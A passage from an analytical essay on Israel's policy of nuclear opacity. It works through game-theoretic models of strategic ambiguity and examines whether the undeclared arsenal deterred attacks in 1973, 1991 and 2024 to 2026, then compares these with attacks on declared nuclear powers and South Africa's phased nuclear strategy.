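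Under full ambiguity, a crazy leader still always invests, but a normal one may not. Hidden weapons do not change the big power's decision, so they help a normal leader only if an attack comes. Investing is worth it exactly when the chance of attack exceeds the normalised cost. If attack were likelier than that, every normal leader would arm, and with these numbers opportunists would hold back. If it were less likely, no normal leader would arm, and opportunists would attack. In equilibrium, a normal leader is indifferent between investing and not investing, so the chance of attack equals the normalised cost, 38%. The attackers are the 38% of big powers with the most to gain, which puts the cutoff at 0.24.

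A big power exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent too. Write s for the chance that a programme succeeds, t for the chance of a crazy leader and x for the chance that a normal leader invests. Then

cutoff = s × t × (c − d_z) + s × (1 − t) × x × (c − d_n)

0.24 = 0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − 1.2) + 0.8 × 0.9 × x × (1 − 0.2) = −0.016 + 0.576x.

This gives x = 0.44. The small state is armed with probability 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44), or 40%, half as often as under disclosure.

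Every type of big power prefers ambiguity to disclosure. A dove faces less danger from weapons it would never attack, and a hawk is less likely to meet them in battle. An opportunist loses information, but with these numbers it gains more from the fall in arming. Even the big power at the cutoff, which loses most from not knowing, gets −0.16 under ambiguity and −0.19 under disclosure.

The normal small state prefers disclosure, which gives it −0.62 against −0.76. Two groups of opportunists account for the difference. Those with gains between 0.24 and 0.7, 23% of all big powers, would spare a state they knew to be armed but attack when they are unsure. Those with gains between 0 and 0.24, another 12%, would attack a state they knew to be unarmed but hold back when they are unsure. Moving from ambiguity to disclosure therefore changes the small state's payoff by

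0.8 × 1 × 0.23 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.12 = 0.184 − 0.048 = 0.136.

A state that invests in nuclear weapons is armed four times out of five, so it loses from being wrongly thought unarmed more often than it gains from being wrongly thought armed.

If the success rate falls to 0.3 and the normalised cost is 0.398, the small state's preference reverses.

| | Armed | Attacked | Normal small state's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
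| Success rate 0.8, disclosure | 80% | 22% | −0.62 |
| Success rate 0.8, ambiguity | 40% | 38% | −0.76 |
| Success rate 0.3, disclosure | 30% | 39.5% | −0.86 |
| Success rate 0.3, ambiguity | 29% | 39.8% | −0.80 |

Attacks are now about equally common under disclosure and ambiguity, but they fall on different states. Under disclosure, nearly all of them hit unarmed states, which lose 2. Under ambiguity, they hit armed and unarmed states alike, and the armed states lose only 1. A state benefits from doubt if its programme will probably fail, because it expects to need to hide that it is unarmed, but prefers disclosure if its programme will probably succeed.

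The big power's preferences also change. A normal leader now invests 97% of the time even under ambiguity, so ambiguity deprives opportunists of useful information while barely reducing arming. Some opportunists would therefore prefer disclosure.

In both examples the two sides disagree about which arrangement is better. They can agree, as Baliga and Sjöström say, if the weapons limit the damage of an attack enough. With the success rate back at 0.8, weapons that recover 1.7 of the 2 lost, and a normalised cost of 0.35, every big power still prefers ambiguity. The small state now prefers it too, though only by −0.70 to −0.71, because a mistaken attack on an armed state does less harm in this case.

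Ambiguity helps only within a narrow range of costs. In the original example, all types of big power prefer ambiguity only if the normalised cost of arming is between about 0.34 and 0.4. Above 0.4, a normal state would stay unarmed even if inspectors could see everything, so the usual argument for inspections is correct. Below 0.34, it arms so readily that some opportunistic big powers would rather know whether it is armed.

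The 44% probability that a government arms can be read as a measure of outsiders' uncertainty, since governments do not decide on weapons programmes at random. Baliga and Sjöström explain that outsiders may not know what a programme would cost a particular state. The state invests if its own cost is low enough, and outsiders can only guess whether it is.

### When the big power asks for inspectors

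The big power's opening message matters when its possible types disagree about inspections. In what Baliga and Sjöström call the mixed inspections equilibrium, opportunists in the middle of the range between doves and hawks send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections. The small state then always invests in weapons and shows any it gets. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, and the small state then arms less often and refuses inspectors.

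This can happen with the 0.3 success rate but not with the 0.8 rate, because at 0.8 every type prefers ambiguity and none would ask for inspectors. At 0.3, the paper's equations imply that big powers with gains between about 0.03 and 0.32, 14% of the total, demand inspectors. After a conciliatory message, a normal leader invests 57% of the time, down from 97%.

A hawk would rather attack an unarmed state, so it has an incentive to sound friendly. The equilibrium holds only if hawks are rare enough, relative to doves, that the small state will risk believing the message. Every type of big power does at least as well in this equilibrium as under full disclosure. The small state in the example gets −0.90, which is worse than under either full disclosure or full ambiguity, because the big powers that demand inspections are the ones that will attack if it has no weapon to show.

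### What changes if the big power can pay

In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012), the political scientist Brett Benson and the economist Quan Wen see less value in doubt. They note that 190 countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while only four stood outside it. It would be strange for so few states to want ambiguity if it were so useful. They also point out that if doubt alone could deter, no state would pay for weapons, and there would then be no reason to suspect any state of having them.

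Benson and Wen model a small state that can choose to arm and a big power that can attack, offer a payment for verified disarmament, or do nothing. A weapons programme always succeeds. The small state is either normal or "motivated", and the big power worries only about weapons in the hands of a motivated one. Benson and Wen solve the game twice, once with the decision to arm hidden and once with inspectors able to see it, and compare the results for different levels of worry and motivation.

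Benson and Wen divide the possibilities into six regions. In five of them, inspections make war less likely or make no difference. In the other, where the big power is moderately worried, ambiguity makes war less likely, and doubt deters in much the way Baliga and Sjöström describe. With inspections, a state seen arming looks motivated, so the big power is readier to attack it, and a normal state may then arm for protection. Without inspections, the big power cannot tell who has armed and does not want to attack a normal state, so it attacks no one, and normal states do not arm. Both sides are then at least as well off as they would be with inspections, but only if the weapon is worth building for use in a war and worth even more to possess in peace. Benson and Wen doubt that many countries fit this description.

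Inspections are also better than ambiguity for securing payments. Wherever the big power might pay under ambiguity, it pays for certain under inspections, because it can verify what it is paying for. Benson and Wen compare these payments with the civilian nuclear help that members of the treaty receive. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation department disbursed $114 million in 2010.

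Benson and Wen conclude that inspections are better in most circumstances, but by this they mean most regions of their diagram, and nobody knows how many real disputes fall into each. Their conclusion also depends on what they assume the big power wants. In their model, the big power gains nothing by attacking a state it knows to be unarmed, so a state that proves it has no weapons is safe. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks such a state. Whether a state should prefer doubt therefore depends heavily on whether its enemy wants to remove its weapons or wants something that the weapons protect.

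### How well the models fit Israel

On this point Israel's situation in the 1960s was closer to Baliga and Sjöström's model. The Arab states' quarrel with Israel was older than the reactor at Dimona, so proof that Israel had no bomb would not have ended it. There was also uncertainty about whether Israel had one, at least until 1967. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) models a country in a similar position, with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to strike first if the country is developing a strong military capacity. Ambiguity can then be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

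But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt partly replaces weapons, while Israel kept others in doubt and built the bomb anyway. One case cannot refute a prediction about probabilities. Still, Israel's motives were strong enough that it seems unlikely to have been close to indifferent about building the bomb.

Since then the uncertainty has mostly gone. In the example, the small state was armed 40% of the time under ambiguity, while hardly anyone now puts the chance that Israel is armed below 95%. Doubt about capability now makes little difference, because an opportunist that is nearly sure a state is armed will act as if it had seen the weapons.

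The small state still has reason to fear sending a bad signal after this change. Suppose the big power is certain that the small state is armed but still thinks there is only a 10% chance that its leader is crazy. Only hawks attack, so the risk is 15%. If the small state announces its weapons without changing the big power's opinion of the leader, the risk stays at 15%. If the announcement convinces the big power that the leader is crazy, the risk rises to 60%. The announcement adds nothing to deterrence, so for a state in Israel's position, all the benefit of silence in this model comes from avoiding a bad signal about its intentions.

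An Israeli announcement would probably be taken to mean that Israel had stopped treating the weapons as a last resort or no longer cared what Washington thought, not that it meant to give bombs to terrorists. Evron (2012) recounts in *Israel's Posture of Nuclear Ambiguity* that the nuclear project met strong American and international objections from early on. Such objections lead to pressure and sanctions, so the penalty for an announcement would probably not be an attack. Baliga and Sjöström mention sanctions as a reason for Israel's silence, but their model has a single big power that judges the small state and decides whether to attack it. Israel, by contrast, has had to deter Egypt, Syria and later Iran while managing the reaction of the United States.

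The United States was roughly a dove in this model. It was never going to attack Israel, so it had little to gain from knowing the truth about Dimona, which fits the end of the American visits. But a dove in the model avoids inspections in order to discourage a state from arming, and by 1969 it was probably too late to discourage Israel.

*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) puts Israel in a zone where the big power offers nothing. Benson and Wen judge that Israel wanted the bomb at least as much as North Korea did, so buying it out would have been expensive, while Israel's weapons worried the United States far less. This explains why Washington bargained with North Korea and not with Israel. The model is less convincing about force. In the same zone the big power attacks with some probability, yet in 1969 Nixon would not even withhold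 Phantom jets from Israel. The model allows that probability to be very small when weapons are cheap to build, but Israel seems to have been in no danger of an American attack, whatever its weapons cost. *Israel's Opacity about Nuclear Weapons* (Doornenbal, 2017), a student thesis, adds Iran as a third player and finds that opacity can last because it also benefits parties other than Israel.

Other theories of concealment fit less well. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, shows that a strong state may want to look weak before a war so that it can surprise its enemy in battle. Looking weak is little use to a state that deters attack by threatening punishment. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* presents a large class of models in which states choose to keep each other uncertain about their strength even though this creates a risk of war. The same risk appears in the worked example,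 where ambiguity halved the chance of weapons and raised the chance of attack from 22% to 38%. States face this risk when their enemies might wrongly think them unarmed, and few enemies are likely to make that mistake about Israel.

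## Did Israel's undeclared arsenal deter its enemies?

Israel's enemies have attacked it many times since it first assembled nuclear devices in 1967, so the weapons do not deter every attack. It is much harder to establish whether they have prevented worse ones. Governments that decide against a war rarely say so or explain why, and the papers that might show their reasons often stay closed. Deterrence rests on "deductive reasoning, not evidence from history", in the words of a U.S. Department of Defense study of the 1991 Gulf War.

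Years without a war are weak evidence. Suppose Israel would avoid a major attack in 95% of years if the weapons made no difference, and in 98% of years if they did deter. Twenty quiet years in a row are then only

(0.98 ÷ 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 1.9

times as likely if the weapons deter. Somebody who started at even odds should end up about 65% confident. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nothing else changed, when a great deal did. Egypt made peace in 1979, the Soviet Union collapsed and so stopped arming Israel's enemies, and Israel's conventional forces pulled further ahead with American help.

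Better evidence comes from what Israel's enemies said among themselves before they acted, and from the weapons and targets they avoided.

Even Israelis who knew the secret disagreed about its value. Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, quotes a 1995 interview with Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the cabinet minister Yisrael Galili. Azaryahu said that Shimon Peres and Moshe Dayan had believed in nuclear deterrence, and that the 1967 and 1973 wars had proved them wrong, because the Arabs thought Israel had the bomb and fought anyway. He had worked for one side of this argument, since Cohen names Galili as a leader of the camp that wanted the army to stay conventional in 1962. The 1967 war is also hardly a test of deterrence, because Israel's devices were days old and Israel struck first, but the 1973 war is a much better one.

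### 1973: a limited war

On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured six years earlier. By the next day Egypt had about 850 tanks and 90,000 men across the Suez Canal. Syrian troops held more than half of the Golan and were a few kilometres from the towns of Galilee. Israel then mobilised its reserves and recovered. When the fighting ended later that month, its army had crossed the canal and could shell the outskirts of Damascus.

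Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) give the fullest account of the war's nuclear side in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, a study for CNA, a research centre funded by the American government. They found that everyone involved thought Israel had a nuclear capability. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, had publicly acknowledged this and had said that Egypt's biological weapons were an adequate deterrent.

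Sadat wanted a military success big enough to force negotiations, not the destruction of Israel or even the recapture of all of Sinai. He had concluded that Washington would do nothing for Egypt as long as Egypt was the defeated party. According to the American journalist Arnaud de Borchgrave, who interviewed him that March, Sadat expected something like the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, a military defeat but a political victory. Syria wanted the Golan back. Its troops had orders not to go past the Jordan River without new authorisation, and on the first day of the war President Hafez al-Assad asked the Soviet Union to call for a ceasefire two days later.

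The best evidence that the arsenal set these limits is a remark Sadat reportedly made in 1977 to Ezer Weizman, then Israel's defence minister, that he had never intended to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". The account is second-hand, and Sadat was speaking four years after the 1973 war to a former enemy with whom he was making peace. Colby and colleagues could not check it because Egypt's security archives for the period are closed.

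There are good reasons to think Sadat would have stopped anyway. The political scientist Yair Evron argues that nuclear weapons did not enter Sadat's calculations, because he never expected to take more than a strip of land reaching to the Sinai passes, 30 to 40 kilometres from the canal. Egypt's advance depended on Soviet anti-aircraft missiles that covered only the area near the canal. When Egypt pushed towards the passes on 14 October, it lost about 250 tanks in a day. Sadat also worried about American intervention, and later wrote that he had not intended to fight the United States.

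Colby and colleagues think that the arsenal probably helped to limit Egypt's aims, but that Sadat paid it little attention while planning. He assumed that Israel would use nuclear weapons only if an invader threatened the state's existence, and he was not planning to go that far. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test. Egypt's conventional weakness would have been reason enough not to invade Israel, and if Sadat never considered invading, the record would look the same whether he was deterred by the arsenal or held back by the weakness of his army.

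Some writers have also credited the arsenal with stopping Syria. On 7 October Syrian forces halted their advance on the Golan with daylight left and little opposition in front of them, and the military historian Martin van Creveld speculated that Israel might have made a veiled nuclear threat to Damascus. Colby and colleagues found that the halt could be explained without one, because the Syrians had lost many men, were short of fuel, feared attacks on their flanks, and had a doctrine of waiting for the next wave of troops.

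In *Tempting Fate*, the political scientist Paul Avey draws on cases like this to argue that a state without nuclear weapons can fight one that has them if it keeps its aims small, because a nuclear strike would then do the nuclear state more harm than good. He thinks Egypt's leaders reasoned this way. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of the book, questions whether Israel knew that Egypt's aims were limited. Sadat seems to have tried to tell Washington, but the message may have arrived only after the fighting started, and Israel's leaders did not clearly understand it. Another War on the Rocks review, *Lessons from Conflicts Between Nuclear and Non-Nuclear States*, adds that winning armies often go further than they planned, as happened in Korea.

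This objection is serious because Sadat was relying on a red line that Israel had never stated, and Israel did not know the limits of the attack it faced. Sadat guessed correctly, but on the second day of the war one of the most powerful men in Israel thought the state might be about to fall.

### Dayan's proposal and the alleged nuclear alert

That man was Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, who had known about the bomb from the start. In 1967 Yitzhak Ya'akov, the army's liaison with the nuclear project, had drawn up a contingency plan codenamed Shimshon, Hebrew for Samson. Ya'akov later told Cohen that two helicopters would have flown an improvised device and its crew to an empty part of eastern Sinai, to explode it there if Israel was about to be destroyed. Cohen thinks the plan was more an exercise than something Israel could have carried out. When Dayan heard about the devices that June,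 he responded that they were "not for now, maybe for the next round".

On 7 October 1973 Dayan came back from the Golan badly shaken, talking about the collapse of the "Third Temple", by which he meant Israel. Azaryahu was waiting outside Golda Meir's office during the meeting that followed, and Galili told him afterwards what had happened. As the generals were leaving, Dayan asked Meir to bring in Shalheveth Freier, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, to discuss ways of demonstrating Israel's nuclear capability. He wanted only to start the preparations, so that Freier's people could act within minutes instead of hours if she later ordered a demonstration. Galili and another minister, Yigal Allon, told her to refuse, and she did.

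Azaryahu was not in the room and was about 90 when he gave Cohen this account in 2008, but there is some support for it. In the 1995 interview that Raz published, Azaryahu had already said that Dayan suggested warning the Arabs by "threats or a test explosion or the like". Haim Bar-Lev, who commanded the southern front, wrote that Meir herself told him of Dayan's despair. According to Bar-Lev, Dayan wanted to fall back to the Sinai passes and, if that failed, to use non-conventional means in the spirit of "let me die with the Philistines", Samson's last words. Bar-Lev heard this from Meir and Azaryahu heard his version from Galili, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Dayan raised the subject, though exactly what he proposed is less certain.

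Dayan apparently thought that a suspected arsenal was not frightening the attackers enough and that a visible one might. Opacity makes this kind of escalation harder. A declared nuclear power can issue a warning or move its bombers, but Israel could not openly threaten its enemies without ending the policy and breaking the 1969 understanding. Galili and Allon correctly expected the conventional army to win.

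A more dramatic story has circulated since 1976, when *Time* reported that Israel had hurriedly assembled 13 bombs in the war's first days. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh went further, claiming that Meir's inner cabinet had armed missiles and aircraft, partly to warn the Arabs and partly to blackmail the United States into sending weapons.

Colby and colleagues spent almost a year investigating this. They searched open and classified American archives, interviewed surviving officials and held a workshop for participants and historians. They found no document recording an alert, and the only American official they found who remembered one was William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the National Security Council staff. He recalled seeing an intelligence report between 7 and 9 October that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. He assumed the warheads were nuclear,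 because the missiles were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary explosives. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary at the time, did not remember the report but gave Quandt an "A grade" for reliability. Henry Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, rejected the story.

Colby and colleagues concluded that Israel probably readied some of its nuclear delivery systems, as a precaution and possibly on Dayan's own authority. They judged it unlikely that Israel meant this as a signal, and they found no basis for Hersh's blackmail claim. The American decision to fly weapons to Israel came days after the report that Quandt remembered. The Soviet airlift to the Arab side and Sadat's rejection of a ceasefire explain that decision better.

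Raz doubts there was any alert in those first days and thinks Quandt has confused it with an incident on 17 October. An American satellite had spotted Soviet Scud missiles near the Nile Delta, and some feared they had nuclear warheads. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, responded by deploying a Jericho battery without camouflage, so that Soviet satellites would see it and Moscow would tell Sadat. The physicist Yuval Ne'eman, Dayan's liaison with the Americans during the war, said that the Egyptians "had to guess which warheads these missiles were armed with".

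Raz's explanation is simpler, since it requires one man to have confused two dates rather than several to have forgotten an alert. But Cohen has since mentioned other evidence that Israel moved nuclear assets to air bases on 7 October, though he has not called it solid. The disagreement does not much affect the question of deterrence, because in both accounts Israel sent Egypt and Syria no nuclear warning in the days when it was losing. Any restraint they showed then must have come from what they already believed. Elazar's uncovered missiles were much more like an opaque threat, but there is no record of what Sadat thought of them, and by then Israeli troops were already crossing the canal.

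The arsenal may have influenced the United States more than Israel's enemies. Quandt and William Colby, the director of the CIA during the war, both recalled that American officials had Israel's weapons at the back of their minds. The weapons gave Washington one more reason not to let Israel become desperate.

### 1991: missiles without chemical warheads

Far more is known about what Saddam Hussein thought of Israel's arsenal, because American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records in 2003, including recordings of his meetings. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) quotes him telling military officials in 1978 that Israel would threaten the Arabs with the atomic bomb as soon as their armies began to deploy. "If they do not have the atom, they will stop," he said. He wanted an Iraqi bomb to cancel out the Israeli one, so that the Arabs could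 fight a long conventional war, in which he thought their larger numbers would give them an advantage, and recover the land they had lost in 1967. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes from the records that his reasons for wanting nuclear weapons were largely offensive.

The best evidence for opaque deterrence is what Saddam Hussein told his own side years before any crisis. He treated Israel's undeclared bomb as a fact and as the main obstacle to the war he wanted. He may have exaggerated, since he was also arguing for an Iraqi bomb. He also had other reasons not to attack, because he respected Israel's conventional forces and was busy fighting Iran from 1980. Still, he had drawn the conclusion Israel intended, though Israel had told him nothing about its weapons.

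Saddam also had a very different idea from Sadat of where Israel's red line lay, since Israel had not stated one. Sadat had assumed that Israel would go nuclear only to save itself from destruction. Saddam thought that a deployment of Arab armies might be enough to bring a nuclear threat, even though Iraq had sent a division to fight Israel on the Syrian front in 1973 without provoking one.

In January 1991, after an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait, Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israel. They damaged roughly 4,000 buildings and injured several hundred people. Twenty Israelis died, nearly all of them from heart attacks or from misusing their gas masks. Iraqi engineers filled the warhead of one missile aimed at Dimona with cement. None of the missiles carried chemicals, although Iraq had a large chemical arsenal and had used it heavily against Iran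 and its own Kurdish population.

Saddam most likely fired on Israel to make it hit back, so that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the other Arab members of the coalition would have to leave. Deterrence by punishment works badly against someone who wants moderate retaliation. Saddam didn't expect a nuclear reply. In a recorded conversation, he predicted that Israel would answer with conventional missiles, and said that Iraq would use its "other warheads" only in return for whatever Israel used. He believed his chemical weapons would deter Israel from using its nuclear weapons.

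*A Pair of Mass Destruction Wild Cards*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, credits American and Israeli leaders jointly for Saddam's decision to hold back his chemical weapons, because they made clear that they would respond by destroying his regime. FAS also attributes his restraint to the threat of retaliation. The American threat is well documented. In early January 1991 James Baker, the secretary of state, gave Iraq a veiled warning that chemical attacks might bring a nuclear response. *Iraq versus the United States*, a chapter of Avey's book based partly on the captured records, finds that Iraqi leaders withheld their chemical and biological weapons for fear of American escalation and kept them in reserve as a deterrent of their own. President Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation, according to Scowcroft, by then his national security adviser, but Saddam evidently did not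 know or believe this.

Palkki, who has studied the same records, is less sure that Baker's warning was decisive. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, a summary of a 2010 talk, reports his reasons. Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons over Kuwait whether or not he used chemical weapons, and Iraq rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. He had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him, so he was not confident that holding back would spare him. Palkki still thinks that deterrence succeeded, through a combination of causes. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013), which also uses captured records, concludes that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role.

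Technical problems are not a good alternative explanation for why Iraq fired no chemical or biological warheads at Israel in 1991. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes, told Saddam that January that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and the Scuds were reaching their targets.

Iraq's Scud attacks on Saudi Arabia offer a limited comparison. Those missiles carried no chemicals either, although Saudi Arabia had no nuclear weapons, only hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil. The American threat could therefore explain Iraq's restraint in both countries, while the Israeli arsenal could explain it only in Israel. But Saddam's remark about "other warheads" was specifically about Israel. Israel's weapons were probably one of several reasons he did not use gas on Israeli cities, and he might well have spared them even without that reason.

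### 2024 to 2026: Iran attacks directly

Historians have no captured recordings from Tehran, so they have to infer what Iran's leaders believed from what those leaders did. The leaders must have had little doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons, since Iranian officials have publicly denounced them for decades.

Until 2024 Iran fought Israel mainly through allies such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. On 1 April that year an Israeli air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed several senior officers of the Revolutionary Guards. On the night of 13 April Iran launched its first direct attack on Israel. The Israeli military counted about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. Iran said it was aiming at military sites in reply to the Damascus strike, and declared the matter closed while the drones were still in the air. Israel and its partners, including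 the United States, Britain, France and Jordan, shot down nearly all of the drones and missiles.

On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 more ballistic missiles, mostly at air bases and the area around the headquarters of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It said it was avenging the killings of Hamas's political leader Ismail Haniyeh, Hezbollah's leader Hassan Nasrallah, and an Iranian general. More got through this time, and some hit the Nevatim air base.

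The next round began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. Iran retaliated over 12 days with more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones, which killed around 30 people in Israel and hit homes, a hospital and an oil refinery as well as military sites. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

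The United States and Israel then opened a larger war together on 28 February 2026. In a letter of 4 May, an American congressman's office wrote that Iranian missiles had targeted the nuclear facilities at Dimona, that Iranian strikes had targeted British bases in Cyprus, and that Saudi Arabia had come under missile and drone attack (Office of Rep. Castro, 2026). The office described the United States as still at war. By June, Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) was discussing what the arsenal could still deter after the American and Israeli operations. Israel did not acknowledge its nuclear weapons at any point during this period.

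The two attacks of 2024 are the clearest evidence that the arsenal did not deter Iran. Iran was answering Israeli strikes, but nobody was bombing Tehran, and it could have kept leaving the fighting to its allies. Instead, it fired hundreds of weapons at Israel proper. Its attacks in 2025 and 2026 are weaker evidence, because a nuclear threat is a poor way to stop a country from retaliating in a war it did not start. Iran was already under heavy attack when it fired, so holding back would not have made it much safer.

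Missile defence probably made the attacks of 2024 easier to contemplate. Israel could stop most of what Iran launched, so neither side had reason to expect damage anywhere near severe enough to warrant a nuclear reply. Effective defences can therefore make retaliation less likely and leave more room for small attacks.

Iran showed some restraint in 2024, aiming mostly at military and intelligence sites and saying afterwards that it had finished. The arsenal may have contributed to this, but so may the threat of Israeli air strikes and American intervention, which Iran had much more reason to expect than a nuclear attack. The restraint weakened once Israel was bombing Iranian cities. In 2026 Iran was willing to fire at the reactor at Dimona, the site most associated with Israel's nuclear weapons, as Iraq had been in 1991. Damaging the reactor would not disarm Israel, since its finished weapons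 do not depend on it from day to day, but Iran evidently did not expect a nuclear response to the attack.

### Attacks on declared nuclear powers

If these failures were the fault of opacity, countries that openly have nuclear weapons should not suffer attacks like these. They do.

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Its ruling generals knew that Britain had nuclear weapons, but they thought it would probably not fight for the islands. Britain fought with conventional forces, and about 900 people died in the war.

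In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers, posing as militants, occupied mountain positions around Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India, which had tested nuclear weapons and declared itself a nuclear power a year earlier, lost more than 500 soldiers driving them out. This comparison is less clean because Pakistan had tested its own weapons in the same month as India. It closely resembles what Saddam had in mind in 1978, a conventional war for territory between two sides whose nuclear arsenals cancel out. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, and Pakistan's defeat suggests that Saddam was too optimistic about such a war.

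Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024 and soon held around 1,000 square kilometres of it. It wanted to draw Russian forces away from other fronts and gain territory to bargain with. Russia has more than 5,000 warheads, and its leaders had repeatedly hinted that they might use them. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said the operation had exposed Russia's red lines as an illusion. Russia took months to retake the territory, using conventional forces with help from North Korean soldiers.

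| Attack | Arsenal of the country attacked | What the attacker was after |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Undeclared | Land Israel had occupied since 1967 |
| Argentina on Britain, 1982 | Declared | Remote islands |
| Iraq on Israel, 1991 | Undeclared | A split in the coalition |
| Pakistan on India, 1999 | Declared | Mountain positions in Kashmir |
| Iran on Israel, 2024 | Undeclared | Retaliation for Israeli strikes |
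| Ukraine on Russia, 2024 | Declared | Border territory and relief on other fronts |
| Iran on British bases in Cyprus, 2026 | Declared | Pressure during a wider war |

In the 2026 war Iran fired at both Israel, which does not acknowledge its nuclear arsenal, and bases belonging to Britain, which does. If an acknowledged arsenal protected its owner much better than an unacknowledged one, Iran should have been more careful with Britain than with Israel. But the bases are not Britain itself, and Britain was less involved in the war, so this shows only that declaring an arsenal does not guarantee protection from attack.

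Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is similar, though Kuwait was not American territory. Saddam's government expected the United States to respond in some way, and took American nuclear weapons very seriously. *Iraq versus the United States* argues that Iraq invaded anyway because it thought the Americans would gain little from using them in a limited war. Egypt's leaders had reasoned in much the same way about Israel. The United States had 21,392 declared warheads in 1990, and Israel had perhaps 10 to 20 undeclared ones in 1973. Neither the size of the arsenal nor whether it was declared seems to have made much difference to the calculation.

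In all these cases the attacker was sure that the weapon existed but doubted that its own act would bring a nuclear strike. Declaring its arsenal would have helped Israel only if it had also set a red line that its enemies believed, even for attacks as small as those in the table. Russia's warnings, for example, did not stop Ukraine from sending troops into Kursk.

The comparison covers only failures, so it cannot show how often each kind of arsenal succeeds. Declared weapons may have prevented some limited attacks that undeclared ones would not have. Counting attacks would not settle the question either, because Israel has had more neighbours willing to fight it than Britain has. But if opacity causes deterrence to fail, it should do so by leading attackers to believe that Israel has no nuclear weapons, and no attacker in these episodes went ahead for that reason.

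### What the arsenal may have deterred

The arsenal did not prevent a limited war for occupied territory, missile attacks on cities and bases, or decades of guerrilla and terrorist attacks. On 7 October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people, most of them inside Israel's pre-1967 borders. Hamas had no reason to fear a nuclear reply in Gaza, because Gaza is so close to Israeli towns that a strike there would have contaminated Israel too.

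The arsenal more plausibly discouraged a conventional invasion aimed at destroying Israel. No coalition of Arab armies has tried one since Israel acquired the bomb. Saddam said in advance that the bomb was an obstacle to a major war, and Sadat's remark to Weizman suggests the same. The main rival explanation is that Israel's enemies expected to lose even a conventional war, as they had in 1967. After 1979 they would also have had to attack without Egypt, which had the largest Arab army. The weapons probably added to their existing caution.

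It is harder to judge whether Israel's arsenal deterred attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had both kinds in 1991 and used neither against Israel. Terrill, who compares the two wars, also treats Egypt's possible use of biological weapons in 1973 as a serious concern. Egypt had received no nuclear warning like Baker's to Iraq, so an American threat cannot explain its restraint. Egypt's limited aims can explain it, because a chemical or biological attack on Israeli cities would have ruined Sadat's plan to inflict losses on Israel and then negotiate. Israel's arsenal made such attacks more dangerous for Iraq and Egypt, but neither case proves that it was the reason they held back.

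Modern Diplomacy calls the arsenal essential for deterring nuclear threats. A nuclear threat is most believable when used for this purpose, but there is no record of whether Israel's arsenal can do this, because no state that has gone to war with Israel has had a nuclear weapon. Israel has tried to keep its enemies from getting one by bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a Syrian one in 2007 and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Its leaders evidently preferred not to rely on their undeclared arsenal to deter an enemy that openly had nuclear weapons.

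## Has opacity worked for other states?

Israel has had a strong army and a friendly superpower as well as an unacknowledged bomb, so it is hard to tell how much the bomb has contributed to its safety. Other governments have tried something similar without all of these advantages. South Africa built bombs but had no ally willing to ignore them. India and Pakistan each had to deter an enemy that probably had the bomb too, which Israel has never had to do in a war. In the last years of Saddam Hussein's rule, Iraq's enemies suspected it of hiding banned weapons when it had almost none.

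### South Africa's three phases

South Africa came under suspicion before it could have made a bomb. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records that a Soviet satellite found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert on 30 July 1977. A week later a second satellite made four more passes, and Moscow told Washington that South Africa was preparing a test. Under pressure from abroad, the South Africans covered the shafts with concrete slabs and left. They did not withdraw the first small quantity of highly enriched uranium, the explosive material for their bombs, from their enrichment plant until January 1978.

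In 1978 the government adopted a nuclear strategy with three phases. In the first, it would neither acknowledge nor deny having nuclear weapons, although the Nuclear Museum in the United States describes this phase as outright denial. If an enemy threatened the country, the government would move to the second phase and secretly tell a foreign power, perhaps the United States, that the weapons existed. If the threat remained, the government would move to the third phase and publicly demonstrate a weapon, for example with a nuclear test.

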